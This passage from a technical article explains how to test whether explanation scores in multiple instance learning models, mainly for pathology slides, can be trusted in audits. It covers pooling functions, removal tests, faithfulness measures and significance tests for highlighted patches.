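Training also limits what one token's score can mean. For each document in the prompt, Albarede and colleagues fine-tuned the model towards the same target logit at every token in the sentence, 4 if the reference answer cites the document and 2 otherwise. This resembles copying a slide's label onto all its patches. The model should learn to give a cited document a high score even at a word like "the", whether or not the document influenced that word.

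Albarede and colleagues interpret the scores as the causal influence of each document on each token, but the training targets support the weaker interpretation that a high score predicts a citation. Testing whether a sentence depended on a document would require removing the document and generating the answer again, and LoDIT was designed to avoid that additional run.

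## Tests of whether score sizes can be trusted in an audit

Explanations of the same prediction often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An auditor therefore has to check an explanation against the model, and the right check depends on the claim.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

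| Claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which items mattered | "The decision rests on these 20 patches" | Run the model on those items alone, then on all the others |
| In what order | "Patch A mattered more than patch B" | Remove items from the top of the ranking and from the bottom, and compare |
| In which direction | "Patch A counts against cancer" | Removing the patch raises the output |
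| By how much | "Patch A adds 0.8 to the logit" | Removing the patch changes the output by that amount, within a stated tolerance |

A test of one claim can favour an explanation that fails another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common measures:

- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change that the scores predict and the change in the model's output. Lower is better.
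- Sufficiency is the fall in the output when the model receives only the selected items. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the model receives everything except the selected items. Higher is better.

For example, a sum-pooled model might score four items 6, 3, 2 and 1. One faulty explanation, A, lists the scores as 4, 5, 2 and 1, and another, B, lists them as 60, 30, 20 and 10. With one item removed at a time, the infidelity is 2 for A and 1,012.5 for B. But A ranks the wrong item first, so removing its top item lowers the output only from 12 to 9, while removing B's lowers it to 6. Keeping only the top item leaves 3 for A and 6 for B. B therefore does better on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, although all its scores are ten times too large.

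Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the intended use has to justify the choice of measure. Their case study is the notice in which US lenders must list their principal reasons for refusing a loan. Evidence about which features mattered may be enough for that list, but a regulator who wants to know how much a postcode lowered applicants' scores needs evidence about size.

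A high correlation between contribution scores and measured effects does not show that the sizes of the scores can be trusted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore separates correlation from effect-size error, the average absolute gap between scores and measured effects. Explanation B has a correlation of 1 but an error of 27, while Explanation A has a correlation of 0.68 and an error of 1. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires scores to predict the effects of interventions within a set tolerance. The interventions must also be of a kind used in the model's training, and many removal tests do not meet this condition.

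### Simple tests and their expected results

Several tests need only the scores and the ability to run the model on altered bags. The table gives the expected results for scores of 6, 3, 2 and 1, with attention weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Test | Sum | Mean | Max | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the original bag | 12 | 3 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Numbers that add up to it | The scores | The scores divided by 4 | The top score alone | The scores times their weights |
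| Change after dropping the item scored 1 | −1 | +0.67 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Output with every item duplicated | 24 | 3 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Output with four zero-scored items added | 12 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.1, if the new items get average weight |

Adding up the scores is the easiest test and the weakest. Scores of 3 for each of the four items also add up to 12, and software can rescale any set of scores to reach the right total. A wrong total shows that the scores are not terms in the sum, but they may still be the correct effects of removing each item. In a mean-pooled bag, those effects add up to zero.

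The most direct test of score sizes is to compare them with the effects of removing items. The auditor uses the pooling function to predict how the output will change without an item, runs the model without it, and records the gap between the predicted and measured changes. The sample should include randomly chosen items and groups as well as the brightest patches. Groups matter because the effects of removing items separately do not generally add up to the effect of removing them together. In the attention example, the separate effects of removing the items scored 6 and 3 add up to 0.62, but removing both lowers the output by 0.77.

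Duplication works even on a vendor's model with hidden item scores, as long as the auditor can see the logit and supply the bag. Only a sum should change. If the model also has a constant $c$, the output rises from $c + \sum_i s_i$ to $c + 2\sum_i s_i$, so

$$c = 2F(B) - F(B \text{ duplicated}) .$$

A model that returns 10 for a bag and 22 for the duplicated bag has a constant of −2, and its items contribute 12.

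Adding zero-scored items is harder because blank glass may not score zero. Under mean and attention pooling, the zero point of the scores is also arbitrary. Adding copies of a patch with a known score avoids both problems because the pooling formula gives the expected output.

Another quick check is that the output of mean, max or attention pooling must lie between the lowest and highest item scores. *xMIL* reports a slide that fails this check. A transformer model scored a head and neck tumour near 0 for human papillomavirus (HPV) infection, yet scored every patch between 0.95 and 0.97 when given that patch alone. No weighted average of those scores can be near 0. Either the patches interact inside the model or a bag of one patch is too unusual for it, so the single-patch scores cannot explain the result.

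Retraining tests whether the scores are evidence about what is being studied, such as a disease or borrowers, and not only about one model. The auditor retrains the model from several random starting points and compares the same items' scores across runs by both size and rank. For mean pooling, the auditor should compare each score's distance from the bag's average, because the zero point can shift between runs. Scores that fail this test may still describe the deployed model correctly.

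### Tasks with known evidence

Nobody knows the correct contribution of each patch on a real slide, so the 2024 experiments in *xMIL* began with bags of handwritten digits, for which the researchers could define the evidence themselves. In the 4-Bags task, the label depends on the digits 8 and 9, and in Adjacent Pairs it depends on consecutive digits. Chraki and colleagues later used both tasks. In the third task, Pos-Neg, a bag is positive if it contains more distinct digits from 4, 6 and 8 than from 5, 7 and 9.

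The table shows how well each kind of score identified supporting and opposing digits, averaged over 30 training runs. A value of 1 is perfect. All rows except the last two use the standard attention model. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

| Scores | 4-Bags | Pos-Neg | Adjacent Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
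| Each item run alone | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Contributions in Additive MIL | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

Attention weights, which have no sign, barely beat random scores on Pos-Neg. Scoring each digit by running the model on it alone worked well on Pos-Neg, where a 6 always counts in favour. This method did worse on Adjacent Pairs because it gives a 3 the same score whatever else is in the bag, although a 3 is evidence only if the bag also contains a 2 or a 4.

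Relevance propagation did well partly because of what it computes. The version in *xMIL* treats the attention weights as fixed. With a linear head that has no constant, coordinate $d$ of the pooled vector $z$ has relevance $w_d z_d$, and item $i$ supplied the fraction $a_i h_{id}/z_d$ of that coordinate. Multiplying the two and adding over the coordinates gives

$$\sum_d w_d\, a_i h_{id} = a_i s_i ,$$

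which is the item's term. It has a sign and adds up to the output, but it is still not the effect of dropping the item.

The contributions in Additive MIL are also exact terms, yet they matched the evidence less well. One reason is that the model itself was worse, with an AUC of 0.77 on Adjacent Pairs compared with 0.88 for standard attention and 0.92 for the transformer. A correct explanation of a poor model will not match the true evidence for the task. The results also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.17 on Pos-Neg compared with 0.01 for relevance propagation on the attention model. Because the true evidence in these tasks is only 1, 0 or −1, none of the results test the sizes of the scores.

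### Removing patches in order

For real slides, the *xMIL* experiments removed patches in order from highest to lowest score and recorded the model's output at each stage. If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the area under the output curve is small. The table gives the average area for correctly classified slides. Random rankings gave between 0.84 and 1.00.

| Task | Attention model: weights | Patches run alone | Relevance propagation | Transformer: attention | Patches run alone | Relevance propagation |
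|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in lymph nodes | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Lung cancer type | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| HPV infection | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| TP53 mutation | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

On average, relevance propagation gave the best ranking in every case, but the results varied widely from slide to slide. For lymph nodes and the attention model, its mean score was 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.38. A method's good average is therefore weak evidence that its heat map for one disputed slide is right.

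The researchers left Additive MIL out of this test, reasoning that its explanations are faithful by design, but that is true only of the terms. Its attention weights change when patches are removed from the bag, so patch dropping would have been informative for Additive MIL too.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues extended the test in 2026 to ten datasets, two patch encoders and three model architectures, 60 settings in all. The tasks included predicting survival and continuous quantities as well as classes. Besides a standard attention model and a transformer, they used MambaMIL, which processes the patches in sequence before attention pooling. They sorted each slide's patches into 100 groups by score and removed the groups one at a time, first from the top of the ranking and then, starting again, from the bottom. Their measure, Symmetric Relevance Gain, is

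$$\text{SRG} = \text{area}_{\text{lowest first}} - \text{area}_{\text{highest first}} .$$

For the example bag under mean pooling, removing the highest scores first gives outputs of 3, 2, 1.5 and 1. Removing the lowest first gives 3, 3.67, 4.5 and 6. The averages of these two sequences differ by 2.42, while a random ranking would give a difference of zero on average.

They ranked six methods and a random baseline on each slide and averaged the ranks. Running the model on each patch alone had the best average rank, 1.8, followed by relevance propagation at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. Attention and two simpler gradient methods had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. Running patches alone did best for the attention model and MambaMIL, and relevance propagation did best for the transformer, where patches exchange information.

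Attention maps often did little better than random rankings, although they were more competitive on classification tasks. The attention example shows how they can do worse than random, because its weights rank the items in the reverse order of their scores. Ranking by weight gives a gain of −2.20, compared with +2.20 for ranking by score. Removing the highest-scoring items from a weighted average always lowers it, which helps explain the success of running patches alone.

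### Order is not size, and removal can mislead

These tests give the same result for any two sets of scores that rank the items in the same order. For the mean-pooled bag, the raw scores, the scores divided by four, the removal effects and the Shapley values all have a gain of 2.42, even though the top item's score ranges from 1 to 6 across the four sets and the last item's from −0.67 to 1. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues leave for future work a test of whether a score's magnitude matches the patch's influence in units of the output.

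Another of their experiments came closer to testing score size. They trained a model to predict the total activity of a gene in small regions of breast tissue, then compared its patch scores with the activity measured at each spot. For the gene FASN, running patches alone, integrated gradients and relevance propagation all reached correlations between 0.54 and 0.78 on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.64. Attention had consistently lower correlations for both genes. These correlations depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, but multiplying every score by ten would leave them unchanged. They also test whether the model learned the right biology, rather than whether the scores describe the model.

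When a model predicts a quantity, the sign of a patch score needs a reference value to show direction. For a score of defective DNA repair with a clinical cut-off of 42, the researchers retrained the model to predict the difference from 42, so that a positive patch score meant evidence for a result above the cut-off. Patch scores obtained this way explain the retrained model, so an auditor would need to check the deployed model separately.

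Removing patches also creates inputs that may be unlike any in the model's training data. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that multiple instance learning avoids this problem because the models accept bags of any size, but the patches left in a bag can still be an unusual mix. After 99 of the 100 steps, a slide of 10,000 patches has only 100 left, all from one end of the ranking. The last step removes those too, so the researchers give the model an array of zeros. The HPV slide, with its single-patch scores near 1, suggests that very small bags can produce strange outputs.

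If a model needs inputs of a fixed size, the auditor must also choose what to put in place of the removed features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that this choice strongly affects how explanation methods rank in such tests. For tissue images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) recommends blurring the removed region or filling it with neighbouring tissue rather than a solid colour. Covert and colleagues objected that blurring may leave evidence behind. An auditor can run the test with two different replacements and treat the result as unresolved if it changes. Retraining the model on inputs without the top-ranked features would make such inputs part of its training data, but the test would then apply to a new model.

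### Sufficient and necessary sets

An audit report usually lists a few patches instead of ranking thousands. Li and Su define three properties for such a selection: sufficiency, necessity and recoverability. Let $f(X)$ be the output on the full bag, $f(X_S)$ the output on the selected set alone, and $f(X_{\neg S})$ the output on the rest. The set is sufficient if $|f(X_S) - f(X)|$ stays below a chosen limit, and necessary if $|f(X_{\neg S}) - f(X)|$ exceeds a chosen limit. Recoverability applies when a graded map is reduced to a list, and requires the output on items scaled by their weights to be close to the output on only the items whose weights are above a cut-off.

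The next table shows how model performance changed, averaged over nine datasets, when Li and Su kept or removed the selected patches.

| Selected patches | Keeping only these | Removing these |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention weights | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest gradients | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| Chosen by GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

Li and Su conclude that the patches with the most attention are neither sufficient nor necessary. Their own data support another possible explanation for the small loss after removal, that a different set of patches can be enough for the same prediction. On breast-tissue slides, they searched for sets of eight patches that preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by at most 0.05. About 73% of slides had at least two such sets with no patch in common. Random sets of eight met these criteria on only 0.4% of slides.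 Removing one set may therefore change nothing, as with ties under max pooling, so failing the necessity test does not prove that patches were irrelevant.

GCE-MIL passes both tests because it changes the model. It trains a selector together with the classifier and pushes it to use about 5% of the patches, so the decision comes to depend on those patches. This is useful for someone building a new system, but it doesn't validate the heat map of an existing one.

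The definition of sufficiency also matters under mean pooling. Keeping only the item scored 6 raises the example output from 3 to 6. The signed measure that Shanklin and colleagues describe gives this item a sufficiency of −3, which counts as better than leaving the output unchanged. Li and Su's absolute measure gives it 3, so it fails any limit below 3. An auditor who wants to show that a few patches reproduce the result needs the absolute measure.

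### Significance tests for highlighted patches

A heat map always has a brightest region, even on healthy tissue. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) test whether a high-attention patch differs from normal tissue by more than chance would explain. They find the normal patches most similar to it, choose the most central of these as a reference, and measure the distance between the two patches' vectors.

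An ordinary p-value would be invalid because it assumes that both patches were chosen without looking at the data. Here, one was chosen for its high attention and the other was found by a search for similarity. Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the observed distance only with distances from data that would have led to the same choices. In a simulation with an extreme attention threshold, the ordinary test produced far too many false positives, while the corrected test kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

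On lymph-node slides from Camelyon16, the corrected test found a significant difference for 57.0% of 1,962 highlighted patches on tumour slides and 3.7% of 297 on normal slides. With a standard Bonferroni correction, the figures were 11.7% and 0%. The slides came from one hospital and included only large tumours, so the results don't show how well the test works with small metastases or differences in staining.

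The test limits the error rate for each patch, not for the whole slide. The 30 normal slides had about ten tested patches each. If the error rate were 5% and the tests were independent, a slide with ten tested patches would have a 40% chance of at least one false finding.

A significant result also doesn't show that the patch affected the decision, because the calculation doesn't use the model's head. Pen ink could differ clearly from normal tissue but add nothing to the cancer logit, or lower it. A small p-value is evidence that a highlighted patch is unusual, but not that its contribution is large.

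### Averaging scores over many cases

Audits often concern a model's general behaviour, so software combines scores from many cases, usually by averaging each feature's absolute scores and ranking the features by the result. All ten developers interviewed for *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) used such rankings. A feature that contributes 1 to every case has the same average as one that contributes 10 to a tenth of the cases and nothing to the rest. Absolute values also hide whether a feature raises the model's output, lowers it or does both.

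Okeson and colleagues show that a feature's rank can depend on how its scores are summarized, using a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains had a higher average absolute score than weekly working hours (0.73 compared with 0.43), but were among the three largest contributions for fewer people (20% compared with 34%). Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by the range between their highest and lowest scores, because a few people had extreme values.

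In a follow-up study, seven of the developers saw features ranked by average, range, range without outliers, and how often each feature was in the top three. They became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. One participant used the additional rankings to find patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, probably an error in the data. The developers worried that comparing four rankings would take too long.

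Mean-pooled terms are smaller on slides with more patches, so averaging them gives more weight to patches on small slides. Under max pooling, an average of traced scores mixes how often a kind of patch is selected with how high it scores. Sum-pooled terms don't have these problems, though their average still hides rare large effects.

Patches also have no fixed identity across slides, so an auditor has to group them by type. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues did this for HPV, using the most relevant 10% of each slide's patches. On average, 51% of the cells in these patches were cancer cells and 18% were inflammatory cells, both inside the tumour. But the slides fell into distinct groups. In one, the inflammatory share was 44%, and in another, the cancer share was 74%. In a third, all the tumours came from the tonsil, and the model seemed to rely on inflammatory cells outside the tumour. The third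 group suggests that the model may have learned where HPV tumours usually grow, which the overall average would not reveal.

### What can be said about size

Innani and colleagues note that US and European approval rules do not specify how much evidence an explanation needs. They recommend combining a gradient-based method with a perturbation test and reporting any disagreement. The pooling function further narrows the choice of test for claims about score size. The table assumes a linear head and an encoder that processes each item separately, except in the last row. All changes are on the logit scale.

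| Pooling | Justified statement about size | Condition | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | "This item adds $s_i$ to the output" | An absent item counts as zero | Drop the item and compare the change with $s_i$; duplicate the bag to find the constant |
| Mean, item replaced | "Replacing this score with $r$ lowers the output by $(s_i - r)/n$" | The report states $r$ and the bag size | Substitute an item scored $r$ and run the model again |
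| Mean, item dropped | "Dropping this item lowers the output by $(s_i - \bar{s})/(n-1)$" | The report gives the bag's mean and size | Drop the item; add items with a known score and check the new mean |
| Max | "This item sets the output, which would fall by its lead over the runner-up" | The model pools scores, not vectors, and the report shows the runner-up | Remove items from the top and compare each output with the next score |
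| Attention | "Dropping this item lowers the output by $a_i(s_i - y)/(1 - a_i)$" | The report shows the score, the weight and the output | Drop single items and groups, and compare the changes with the formula |
| Any, with a non-linear head or an encoder that mixes items | "This removal changed the output by the measured amount" | The report describes exactly what was removed and what replaced it | Alter the original input and run the whole model again |
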